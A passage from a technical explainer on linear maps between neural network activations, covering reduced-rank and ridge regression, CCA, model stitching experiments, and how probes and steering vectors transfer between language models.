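When there are fewer texts than coordinates in A, least squares usually reproduces Y exactly. The predicted components are then the principal components of B's activations, so network A has no influence on which directions the map keeps.

Ridge reduced-rank regression minimises ‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖² over matrices of rank at most k. *Reduced rank regression via adaptive nuclear norm penalization* (2012) credits the method to Mukherjee and Zhu, and recommends it especially when the predictors are highly correlated. To solve it, we append √λ times the identity matrix below X and the same number of rows of zeros below Y. The squared error on the added rows is λ‖M‖², so ordinary reduced-rank regression on the enlarged data solves the ridge problem, and the proof above still applies. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* fits its maps between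 neural activity patterns this way.

The result is W_λ V_k V_kᵀ, where W_λ is the full-rank ridge map and V_k holds the top k right singular vectors of the enlarged predictions. These vectors are also the top k eigenvectors of YᵀXW_λ, so V_k can be computed without building the enlarged matrices.

An easy mistake is to use the principal components of XW_λ instead. The main text of Wu and Pillow's tutorial does this, but the derivation in its appendix leads to YᵀXW_λ. Suppose the activations have total squared size s² along a principal direction of A. In the correct version, ridge multiplies that direction's influence on the choice of V_k by s²/(s² + λ). The version based on XW_λ multiplies it by the square of this factor, which discounts A's weak directions twice. Both versions produce a map of rank k, but only the correct one is sure to minimise the penalised error.

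Wu and Pillow tested the method on simulated data with 50 inputs, 50 outputs, heavy noise and a true map of rank 2. With few samples, the ridge penalty greatly reduced the error in recovering the true map. They also predicted the activity of 37 neurons in area V2 of a primate's visual cortex from the activity of 111 neurons in area V1. The penalty improved held-out predictions at every rank from 1 to 10, with larger gains at higher ranks.

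### Computing the map

Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, prove that three formulas for the solution give the same map, and compare their speed and precision. The first is the three-step procedure above. The second rescales A's activations to equal variance before any decomposition. The third starts from the singular value decomposition of X.

The three-step procedure needs only XᵀX and XᵀY, because the predicted components are the eigenvectors of YᵀXW. We can add up these two matrices batch by batch, so we don't have to hold the activations for millions of tokens in memory at once. If both networks have width d and n is much larger than d, forming the matrices takes about nd² operations, while decomposing X takes about ten times as many. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, decomposing X is faster. In the timing tests, the three-step procedure was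 the fastest whenever n was at least d.

Numerical precision can matter more than speed. In one test, the input had 1,000 coordinates but a rank of at most 500, and the map's rank was limited to 900. With a million samples and 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor, the mean squared error was 0.05 for the three-step procedure, 5.6 for the method that decomposes X and 33 for the method that rescales it. With 10,000 samples and 64-bit arithmetic, all three had an error of 0.038. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven therefore recommend 64-bit arithmetic when X may be rank-deficient or nearly so, although it took up to 14 times as long on the graphics processor. Activations are always rank-deficient when there are fewer texts than coordinates.

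### Truncating the weights

One shortcut is to fit W and keep only its k largest singular values. The resulting rank-k map M minimises the difference between the weights, ‖M − W‖², whereas reduced-rank regression minimises the difference between the predictions, ‖XM − XW‖². The two methods agree when A's activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the three-coordinate example.

Suppose instead that A has two independent coordinates, topic with variance 1 and text length with variance 9. The map multiplies topic by 2 and length by 1, and sends them to perpendicular directions in B. The variance that each contributes to the predictions is its variance in A times the square of its weight:

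- topic: 1 × 2² = 4
- length: 9 × 1² = 9

Truncating W to rank 1 keeps topic, because topic has the larger weight, and explains 4/13 (31%) of the predicted variance. Reduced-rank regression, starting from the same W, keeps length instead and explains 69%. Wu and Pillow give this example without labelling the coordinates.

One of the formulas that Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven compare relates the two procedures. If we first rescale A's coordinates to unit variance, we must multiply each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to keep the map the same. In the example, the weights become 2 for topic and 3 for length. Truncating these rescaled weights and then undoing the rescaling gives exactly the reduced-rank solution.

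Reduced-rank regression is the better choice for mapping typical activations because it minimises error on them. For a steering vector, neither reduced-rank regression nor truncation is clearly right. The vector may point in a direction along which A's activations hardly vary, and reduced-rank regression gives such directions little weight when it chooses what to keep. Truncation does not penalise low variance, but it may drop these directions because their weights are small.

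### Principal components in both networks

Another procedure reduces both spaces before fitting anything. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it in UNLOCK, a method for transferring a behaviour such as step-by-step reasoning from one language model to another without training. They run both models on the same small set of unlabelled questions and record the activation at the last token. For each pair of layers at the same relative depth, they then fit the map as follows:

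1. Take the top k right singular vectors of X as the columns of a matrix P_A, and those of Y as the columns of P_B.
2. Express each activation by its k coordinates, giving XP_A and YP_B.
3. Fit a k-by-k matrix from XP_A to YP_B by least squares.
4. Combine the pieces into a map between the full spaces. It projects onto P_A, applies the small matrix and then uses P_Bᵀ to return to B's full width.

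They use grid search on a development set to choose k together with other settings, such as the number of questions and the steering strength. The map transfers a direction computed from the difference between the source model's activations with and without the behaviour.

We can write the result in terms of the ordinary least-squares map W. Since the columns of P_A are singular vectors of X, the k-by-k matrix equals P_AᵀWP_B, and the combined map is

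P_A P_Aᵀ W P_B P_Bᵀ

UNLOCK's map is the full map with a projection on each side. Reduced-rank regression projects only on B's side, and it chooses that projection from the predictions. UNLOCK chooses directions separately for each network, so it keeps those along which A's and B's activations vary most, whether or not A's directions are related to B's. At the same k, UNLOCK's training error can never be lower than that of reduced-rank regression.

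Wu and Pillow discuss a related method, principal component regression, which predicts all of Y from the top principal components of X. They warn that these components need not be the most predictive. A direction in X that has no effect on the predictions, which neuroscientists call a private dimension, can still have very large variance.

With little data, UNLOCK may predict new activations better than plain reduced-rank regression, even though it fits the training data less well. Balasubramanian and colleagues use far fewer questions than either model has coordinates, so reduced-rank regression would normally choose B's own principal components, as UNLOCK does. The methods then differ only in UNLOCK's projection on A's side, which deletes the noisy low-variance directions that ridge regression would only shrink.

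The formulas in UNLOCK use raw activations without subtracting the mean, so one of the k directions in each space may mostly represent the average activation. Wu and Pillow note that keeping the mean generally adds one to the rank a map needs, so a rank from UNLOCK is not directly comparable with one from centred data.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction u in A and a direction v in B that maximize the correlation between Xu and Yv. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a pair can rank first even if it accounts for almost none of the variance in B. CCA treats the two networks symmetrically, while reduced-rank regression predicts one from the other.

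Wu and Pillow note that CCA and reduced-rank regression nevertheless give equivalent solutions if we first whiten Y so that it has equal variance in every direction. We can therefore turn CCA into a map of rank k by whitening Y, applying reduced-rank regression and then undoing the whitening.

We extend the two-coordinate example to compare all four procedures. Network B now has noise along the directions for topic and length. Both networks also represent tense, which has little variance but can be predicted perfectly from A. Finally, each network has a private direction with variance 100 that is unrelated to anything in the other network. All coordinates are independent.

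| Property | Variance in A | Weight | Predicted variance in B | Total variance in B | Squared correlation | Kept first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | Truncating W |
| Length | 9 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | Reduced-rank regression |
| Tense | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | CCA |
| Private | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Principal components in both networks |

The variance that each procedure explains in B, out of a possible 13.36, is:

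| Procedure | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-rank regression | 9 | 13 | 13.36 | 13.36 |
| Truncating W | 4 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 13.36 |
| Principal components in both networks | 0 | 9 | 13 | 13.36 |
| CCA | 0.36 | 9.36 | 13.36 | 13.36 |

Reduced-rank regression provably explains the most variance at every rank. But a probe for tense would need rank 1 with CCA, rank 2 with truncated weights, rank 3 with reduced-rank regression, and rank 4 with principal components in both networks. So the rank at which a property appears depends on the procedure as well as on the networks.

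Wu and Pillow propose an index for judging whether it is safe to reduce A to its principal components. It compares the variance of the map's predictions with the largest and smallest values that rotating the map relative to A's activations could produce. The index is 1 when the map's strongest directions coincide with A's largest principal components and 0 when they coincide with the smallest. In the four-coordinate example it is about 0.004, because A's largest component is private.

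Because CCA ignores scale, it tends to overemphasise directions with low magnitude and high noise, as Csiszárik and colleagues note. When there are fewer texts than coordinates in A, it can also find a perfect correlation for almost any direction in B, even if the networks are unrelated.

Reduced-rank regression has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the scale of B's coordinates. If we multiply one coordinate of B by 10, the full-rank least-squares map changes in only one column, which is multiplied by 10. The low-rank map may change completely, because that coordinate's predicted variance is now 100 times as large and may take up one of the map's k directions. In some language models, a few coordinates in late layers have high variance, and they can take up the map's first directions if A predicts them well. Normalising B's activations before fitting therefore affects the rank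 curve as well as the overall error.

Wu and Pillow describe a version that weights errors by the inverse of the noise covariance, so errors in noisy directions count less. On the visual-cortex recordings, it improved on the standard method at ranks above 3, but by less than ridge did. They suggest the improvement was smaller because the noise covariance is hard to estimate from limited data.

### Counting parameters

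Suppose we write a rank-k map as a product AB, where A now denotes the d_A-by-k factor and B the k-by-d_B factor. The factors contain k(d_A + d_B) numbers, but some of these are redundant. For any invertible k-by-k matrix L, replacing A by AL and B by L⁻¹B leaves the product unchanged. L has k² entries, so the number of free parameters is

k(d_A + d_B − k)

For a map from a model of width 2,048 to one of width 3,072, the counts are:

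| Rank | Free parameters | Share of full rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,464 | 0.3% |
| 128 | 638,976 | 10.2% |
| 714 | 3,145,884 | 50% |
| 2,048 (full) | 6,291,456 | 100% |

A constant offset adds 3,072 parameters at any rank. At low ranks, each new direction adds about 5,000 parameters. Later directions add fewer, so a map at about a third of the full rank has half the parameters of a full-rank map.

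The redundancy also means that if we obtain A and B by training, the individual columns of A and rows of B have no meaning, and only the subspaces they span are determined. To get directions we can compare between two fits, we can take the singular value decomposition of the product AB, which fixes the directions up to sign unless two singular values are equal.

### Training a map at low rank

We can also start with random factors and train the product AB by gradient descent. If the loss is the squared error ‖XAB − Y‖², training can at best match W_k, so the closed-form solution is preferable unless the matrices are too large to decompose. Training is useful when the loss measures something else, such as how well network B performs its task on the mapped activations. Csiszárik and colleagues found that maps trained this way outperformed reduced-rank regression at ranks 4, 8 and 16.

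Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compared training a map at a fixed rank with truncating a trained full-rank map. Their maps, called lenses, connect layers of one model. A lens linearly maps an activation from inside a language model to the form its output layer takes as input, then applies that layer to predict the next token. They trained each lens to match the model's final predictions, measuring the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

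They wrote each low-rank map as the identity matrix plus a product of two thin matrices, so the limit applies only to the map's departure from the identity. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and width 768, the results were:

| Rank of the departure | Trained weights, relative to full rank | KL, lens on last layer | KL, mean over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 1.037 |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.055 | 0.799 |
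| 64 | 16.7% | 0.043 | 0.600 |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.040 | 0.574 |
| 384 | 100% | 0.036 | 0.539 |
| Full | 100% | 0.041 | 0.543 |

At rank 384 the two factors contain as many numbers as a full matrix, although only three-quarters of them are free.

Truncating the full-rank lens on the last layer to rank 64 raised its KL by 54%, but a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank one. Repeating the full-rank training with different random seeds gave KLs between 0.039 and 0.049, so the 7% gap is within the variation between runs, but the 54% gap is not. The best rank-64 approximation of the full-rank departure kept only 59% of its sum of squared entries. The full-rank solution was therefore not a low-rank map plus noise, and training at rank 64 found a different solution that worked almost as well.

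Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that two maps can have very different weights and still give nearly the same predictions. The maps need to agree only on the activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. Truncation ignores both conditions. Reduced-rank regression would account for which activations the model produces, since it weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, but not for which differences affect the output. The comparison includes truncated, randomly projected and retrained maps, but not one reduced by regression, so we can't tell how much of the 54% comes from each cause.

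These results do not show that 64 directions would be enough to connect two different models. All the layers of GPT-2 write to the same residual stream, so the identity is a reasonable map between them, and the trained part only has to correct it. Because the identity has full rank, even the rank-1 lens passes on nearly all 768 dimensions. Two separately trained models do not share coordinates, and a low-rank map between them has to carry everything through its k directions.

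## Model stitching: running one network on another's activations

Model stitching tests whether network B can use activations mapped from network A. Variance explained measures only how close the mapped activations are to B's own. In stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced for image networks, we run B's late layers on the mapped activations and score the output on an ordinary task, such as classifying images or predicting the next word.

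### What a stitched network tests

Let A_early be the function that A's layers compute up to the join, and B_late the function that B's layers compute after it. For an input t, the output of the stitched network is

B_late(A_early(t)W + b)

We freeze the weights of both networks and fit only W and b. In an image network, an activation is a grid of vectors, and researchers usually apply the same W to each one. In a transformer, they apply it to each token's vector.

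The usual score is relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by B's. If it is near 100%, researchers conclude that A's activations contain the information B's late layers use, in a form that differs from B's by at most an affine map. This conclusion holds only if the map is simple, because a large trained network in its place could solve much of the task by itself.

A similarity index such as CKA doesn't measure how a network uses its activations, so it can give different results from stitching. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a trained ResNet image classifier to itself through a map that started as the identity, which left the network unchanged at first. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between mapped and original activations while keeping the network's outputs correct. CKA fell below 0.7 but accuracy hardly changed, whereas CKA averaged 0.92 in their ordinary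 stitches between separately trained ResNets. High CKA also doesn't guarantee that B can use the activations. Rotating them leaves CKA unchanged, but B's late layers will usually fail on randomly rotated activations.

### Direct matching and task-loss matching

There are two ways to fit the map. Direct matching makes XW + b close to Y, usually by least squares, and uses neither labels nor B's late layers. Task-loss matching adjusts W and b by gradient descent to reduce the whole stitched network's output error on training inputs. The target can be the correct label or B's own output probabilities. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used B's outputs and found that the two targets gave highly correlated results.

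A short calculation shows where the two methods can differ. Let δ be the error in the mapped activation for one input. If the target is B's own output, the loss is lowest at δ = 0, and a small error raises it by about

½ δHδᵀ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. H is large in directions that strongly affect B's output and zero in directions that have no effect. Direct matching ignores H and counts errors in all directions equally.

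If H were the same for every input, the full-rank least-squares map would already minimise the task loss on the training data. For centred data, the derivative of the total loss with respect to W would be Xᵀ(XW − Y)H, which is zero for the least-squares map because XᵀXW = XᵀY. At full rank, task-loss matching can therefore do better only if H varies between inputs or the errors are too large for the approximation. Under a rank limit, H matters even when it is constant, because the map can keep only some of the directions. This is one possible reason why task-loss matching did better than reduced-rank regression in the low-rank experiments of 2021.

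The same formula shows a weakness of task-loss matching. Where H is zero, training can move the mapped activations any distance from B's real ones without raising the loss. When the target is the correct labels, B's own activations also no longer minimise the loss on inputs where B is unsure or wrong, so training can lower the loss by moving the mapped activations away from them.

### The experiments of 2021

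Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They used Tiny-10, a simple ten-layer network, and ResNet-20, both trained to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They also used Inception V1, trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces. Each stitch connected a layer in one network to the same layer in the other.

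Task-loss matching came close to the original accuracy on ResNet-20. Its lowest relative accuracy was 80%, at a join after the first layer. Direct matching did much worse overall and collapsed on several layers. It still worked fairly well at almost every layer of Tiny-10 and in part of ResNet-20. Wider versions of ResNet-20 were easier to stitch.

Task-loss training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution when started from random maps (50 were tried), but it consistently did well from the least-squares map. In Tiny-10, variance explained and CKA both fell during this training as the stitched network's performance improved, so B did better on activations less similar to its own. Csiszárik and colleagues took this to mean that least squares doesn't account for the boundaries B uses to separate classes.

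Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) worked on stitching at the same time, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They stitched together networks of the same architecture that differed in random seed, width, amount of training, or whether they had learned from labels. The stitched networks lost little accuracy, which Bansal and colleagues took as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

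### The objection to task-loss matching

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, reported a result that was hard to reconcile with this idea: when they stitched small ResNets at layers that did not correspond, accuracy could stay high if A's layer came much later in its network than B's did. They suspected that the map produced activations that differed from the ones B normally receives but led to similar outputs.

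Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion in two ways in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. In the first test, they checked whether a measure ranks each layer as most similar to itself among the layers of its own network. In the second, they checked whether it ranks each layer as most similar to the corresponding layer of another network with the same architecture. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10. They compared eight layers in each ResNet and twelve in each transformer, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

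| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, size of error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

With task-loss matching, a different layer of the same network often scored higher than the layer itself. Every map started from the direct-matching solution, which didn't have this problem, so training on the task loss must have caused it. Small differences may have decided many of these rankings, because task-loss matching gave excellent accuracy for most pairs of layers. But accuracy that is excellent for most pairs is little help in identifying which layers are alike. The case for direct matching is also weaker for transformers, because between two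 transformers the layer with the highest accuracy was the corresponding one only slightly more often than chance.

Balogh and Jelasity tested the trained maps by building a detector for each layer that distinguishes its usual activations from those produced by unrelated images. They then measured how well the detector separated B's real activations from the mapped ones. After task-loss matching, the separation was complete for most pairs of layers. It was high even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map could have stayed at the identity. After direct matching, the mapped activations looked normal to the detector whenever the stitched network was accurate.

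They also tested whether each measure tracks differences in probe accuracy. In one test, they progressively lowered the rank of a layer's activations and checked whether similarity to the original activations fell along with probe accuracy. Across two architectures and three datasets, the rank correlation with probe accuracy was 0.86–0.92 for direct-matching accuracy and 0.63–0.90 for CKA. Direct matching therefore seems better than CKA at detecting the loss of information that a probe would use.

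Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure of task-loss matching as evidence that two networks are not similar, since the map failed even though it was trained on the task itself. This inference holds only if training found the best map, which is why Csiszárik and colleagues describe the accuracy of a stitched network as a lower bound.

### Stitching networks that have nothing in common

The clearest evidence against task-loss matching comes from pairs of networks that could not have learned the same thing. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise plain coloured squares and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then fed coloured squares to the first network and trained a map from its activations into the second, with a digit assigned to each colour as its label. The stitched network gave the assigned digit 100%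 of the time at every layer. The digit network was 99% accurate on its own task.

They then replaced the first network with ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make thousands of examples of each. These also stitched successfully into a digit network. They repeated the test with random vectors for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. Stitching these into an ImageNet classifier failed at the two earliest joins (under 5% accuracy) but reached 97–100% at the four later ones. The classifier's own accuracy on photographs was 76%.

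In a third experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers, because the map learned to swap the classes.

Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. When they added more noise to the random vectors, the clusters became harder to separate and the stitched network's accuracy fell. The geometry supports this explanation. If ten cluster centres span a nine-dimensional affine subspace, an affine map can send them to any ten points, and its matrix W needs a rank of at most 9. A stitch can therefore succeed on a ten-class task using only nine directions, even if the two networks share nothing except that each separates ten classes.

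Direct matching is much less prone to this problem because the map is fitted to send each input's activation in A to B's activation for the same input, not to a convenient target for each class. The score can still be high when the networks share only the classes, if B's activations are little more than ten tight clusters, which is most likely near the output.

### Matching the later layers as well

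Direct matching can miss real similarity, because an error that is small in total may lie in a direction that B's late layers amplify. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose a method that takes B's late layers into account without using labels. Let Y_l be B's own activations at layer l, and let Ŷ_l be the activations at that layer when B runs on the mapped input. For a join at layer j, functional latent alignment chooses the map that minimises

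c_j ‖Ŷ_j − Y_j‖/‖Y_j‖ + … + c_p ‖Ŷ_p − Y_p‖/‖Y_p‖

where p is the last layer before the output and the weights c add up to 1. By default all the weights are equal. The first term alone is direct matching. The later terms penalise errors according to their effect on the rest of the network. Athanasiadis and colleagues left out the output layer so that the map could not exploit irregularities in B's decision boundaries.

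They also argue that Balogh and Jelasity put direct matching at a disadvantage by fitting each map on only 100 images and not updating the averages the networks use for normalisation. In their own comparisons, they fitted each map on the full training set.

One of their tests used adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. The ordinary ResNet-18s classified about 94% of normal images correctly and no adversarial ones. Joining two of these networks with a map trained on adversarial images by task-loss matching gave the stitched network some accuracy on adversarial images but lowered its accuracy on normal ones. Neither network could classify adversarial images on its own, so the map must have supplied this ability. Direct matching and functional latent alignment did not show this effect.

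In another test, each training image carried a small marker that revealed its class. Neither network had seen such markers before. Maps trained on the task learned to rely on the markers and did worse on clean images. The two label-free methods kept their accuracy on clean images, though they also picked up some markers when the networks had been trained on different datasets.

The results for distant layers are less favourable to Balogh and Jelasity. Functional latent alignment, which uses no labels, also produced accurate stitches from late layers of A into much earlier layers of B. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that this is a property of the networks and not a side effect of training on the task. B's early layers can apparently pass on information that A has already processed, but B's late layers can't do the processing that an activation from an early layer of A still needs. When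 the scores for the two directions were averaged, each layer was most similar to itself.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no one has an independent measure of functional similarity to check these methods against, and all their experiments are on image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) examines networks that rely on different cues. It attributes the misleading successes to stitching's failure to account for which input changes each network is insensitive to.

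### Language models of one family

Next-word prediction is a harder test than ten-class image classification because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so separating activations into a few clusters isn't enough. Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of models from the same family by direct matching, fitting maps in both directions at once with an extra penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. The scores below are cross-entropy losses on web text (lower is better). A is the smaller model in each pair.

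| Models | A alone | B alone | A's early layers, B's late layers | B's early layers, A's late layers | B mapped to A and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original models and limited by the smaller one. This description fits the stitch from GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium, which matched GPT-2 Small. The other five stitches did worse than either model alone, so the mapping itself also hurt performance. Stitching Gemma's 2B model into its 9B model raised the loss by 0.92 over the 9B model alone, which multiplies perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between) by 2.5.

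The last column shows how much of this could be due to rank. Mapping B's activations into A's narrower space and back gives a map from B to itself whose rank is at most A's width. For Gemma, this round trip raised the loss by 0.30, so the smaller model's width accounts for at most a third of the 0.92. The rest comes from differences in what the two models' early layers compute, or from relations between them that an affine map can't represent.

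A good fit does not guarantee a working stitch, even between models in the same family. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one model could pass useful reasoning to another by mapping activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M on questions that require several steps of reasoning. After normalisation, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own. Replacing the larger model's activations with the mapped ones consistently damaged its answers, even when they were rescaled to the right length. Adding them at low strength made no clear difference. The smaller model's activations may have contained little information that the larger model could use, but that would not explain why replacement did so much harm.

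### Joining different families

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) chose two models that have the same tokenizer, width and depth but come from different families. They used a version of Pythia, which is a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward from token to token. Both have about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Earlier work had combined different architectures, but according to Kotama and colleagues it either fine-tuned the combined model (as in Manticore, which mixes a transformer with another recurrent design) or used at most one pretrained model. Fine-tuning makes it impossible to tell whether the original networks were compatible.

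NinaXander's map, which Kotama and colleagues call an adapter, is nonlinear. Each model has a small encoder into a shared space and a small decoder out of it. An activation goes from Pythia to RWKV through Pythia's encoder and then RWKV's decoder. Kotama and colleagues trained each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations, and the two encoders to produce matching outputs for the same token. Training never used the stitched model's output, so the method is closer to direct matching than to task-loss matching. They used one adapter for all 32 layers.

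The stitched models answered multiple-choice science questions far better than chance (about 25%), but none matched Pythia alone. These are the results with Pythia's layers first:

| Layers | ARC-Easy | Gain over Pythia's layers alone | SciQ | Gain over Pythia's layers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Pythia, 27 RWKV | 62.2% | 35.4 points | 69.2% | 38.7 points |
| 9 Pythia, 23 RWKV | 57.3% | 27.6 points | 64.6% | 31.6 points |
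| 17 Pythia, 15 RWKV | 57.5% | 16.9 points | 68.0% | 17.9 points |
| 25 Pythia, 7 RWKV | 59.6% | 2.1 points | 69.9% | 0.5 points |
| All Pythia | 65.3% | – | 81.0% | – |
| All RWKV | 61.8% | – | 67.0% | – |

Each gain is the stitched model's accuracy minus that of the same Pythia layers connected directly to Pythia's output layer. RWKV's layers added almost nothing when joined after 25 Pythia layers, since Pythia's activations already contained most of the answer. When the join came after only 5 Pythia layers, RWKV did nearly all of the computation. The middle join is therefore the most informative. RWKV's layers raised accuracy there by 17–18 points, although some of that gain may only reflect that mid-layer activations are not yet in the form the output layer needs.

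With RWKV's layers first, accuracy fell steadily as the join moved deeper, from 59.6% on ARC-Easy after 5 layers to 47.0% after 25. The adapter, rather than the difference between the families, caused part of the loss. Pythia's SciQ score fell from 81.0% to 74.8% when Kotama and colleagues passed its own activations through its encoder and decoder after layer 5, and to 70.9% when they used RWKV's activations instead.

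These stitches worked even though CKA between corresponding layers of the two models averaged only 0.05, compared with 0.03 between other layers. Kotama and colleagues computed CKA on raw activations, where a few coordinates with large variance can dominate the result, but the adapter rescaled every coordinate first.

They also replaced the adapter with an affine map fitted by ridge regression. This raised or lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points from Pythia to RWKV, but lowered it by 8–23 points from RWKV to Pythia. Yet affine maps explained similar shares of the variance in the two directions (0.54 into RWKV and 0.49 into Pythia), so variance explained was again a poor guide to how well the receiving model would perform.

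The stitched models lost much more on text unlike the adapter's training data, which consisted of instructions and responses. On Wikipedia articles, RWKV alone had a perplexity of 11.3 and Pythia alone 16.2. The stitch with 5 Pythia layers had 45.0, and the reverse stitch with 5 RWKV layers had 93.9. An affine map fitted on other Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity of the stitch with 5 Pythia layers to 21.7, so much of the increase came from the adapter's narrow training data. That was still almost twice the perplexity of RWKV alone.

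## Transferring probes and steering vectors through a map

A stitched network works only if network B can use the whole mapped activation. Transferring a single probe or steering vector is easier, because the map has to preserve only one direction. But probes and steering vectors need different maps, and using the wrong one can make the transfer fail.

### The two transfer rules

Write W_AB for the map from A to B, with offset b, and W_BA for the map from B to A, with offset a. Let s be a steering vector for A. Adding s to an activation x moves the predicted activation of B from xW_AB + b to (x + s)W_AB + b. The offset cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for B is

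sW_AB

A probe is a scoring rule, not a displacement. Let v be a probe for A, written as a column of weights, so that its score is xv. To use it on an activation y of B, we predict A's activation, yW_BA + a, and then apply v. The score is yW_BAv + av. The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts the threshold without changing the ranking. The probe for B is therefore

W_BAv

Written as a row, this is vᵀW_BAᵀ, so the probe reaches B through the transpose of the map from B to A.

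Suppose A's two coordinates are sentiment and formality, and B's are sentiment and the sum of the two. Then W_AB has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), W_BA has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and each map undoes the other. In A, the steering vector and the probe for sentiment are both (1, 0). The steering rule gives (1, 1), because raising sentiment by 1 raises both of B's coordinates. The probe rule gives (1, 0), because B's first coordinate is sentiment alone.

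If we swap the rules, neither the steering vector nor the probe isolates sentiment. Adding (1, 0) to B's activation raises sentiment but lowers formality by the same amount, because the second coordinate, which is their sum, doesn't change. Using (1, 1) as a probe gives twice the sentiment plus the formality, so a very formal negative review can outscore an informal positive one.

When the two maps invert each other, the rules agree for every vector only if W_AB is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If W_AB also rescales every vector by the same factor, the two results differ in length but not in direction. With any other map, the rules still agree on direction for vectors along the map's singular directions in A. Maps fitted separately by regression do not invert each other exactly, and cannot if the widths differ. If the map has a low rank, the transferred probe also loses any part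 of v outside the directions the map carries.

Some researchers use a mean difference as a probe, in which case either rule is defensible. If the map is exact, the steering rule gives B's own mean difference, while the probe rule gives a probe that reproduces A's scores on B's activations.

### Measuring transfer

Accuracy is the simplest measure for a probe, but it depends on the threshold, which may need resetting after the transfer. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

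We can compare a transferred probe with B's own by subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC and dividing the transferred probe's result by that of B's own probe. If B's own probe scores 0.96 and the transferred one 0.88, the transferred probe keeps 0.38/0.46, or 83%, of the above-chance performance. This ratio understates the loss when B's own probe is nearly perfect. Sadeghi and Becker calculate that a probe can lose a third of the separation between the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the score, and still keep about 85% by this measure.

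Steering more strongly has a larger effect but also disrupts unrelated text more, so Sadeghi and Becker compare steering vectors at a fixed side effect. The side effect is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on 200 neutral sentences. They test each vector at six strengths and interpolate to the strength at which its side effect matches a small value shared by all vectors. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones at the end of a review. Dividing a transferred vector's effect by the effect of B's own mean difference gives the share of native steering that transfers.

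### General text and task text

A map needs paired activations but no labels, so we can fit it on any text. General text, such as Wikipedia sentences, has no special connection to the concept that the probe or steering vector represents. Task text is the kind of text the probe or steering vector is used on, such as reviews for a sentiment probe.

Fitting the map on task text is the weaker test of shared structure, and in the extreme case it tests nothing. Suppose we fit the map by least squares on the same texts that define A's steering vector, and there are fewer texts than coordinates in A. The map then normally fits those texts exactly, even if the networks are unrelated. It therefore sends A's mean difference to B's, so the transferred vector is the same as B's own steering vector and works equally well.

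Adding texts does not necessarily solve this. Let z be the column of labels with its mean subtracted. For centred X and Y, zᵀX is A's mean difference and zᵀY is B's, up to the same constant. If some probe v fits the labels exactly, so that z = Xv, then

zᵀ(XW − Y) = vᵀXᵀ(XW − Y) = 0

because the least-squares map satisfies XᵀXW = XᵀY. A's mean difference again lands exactly on B's.

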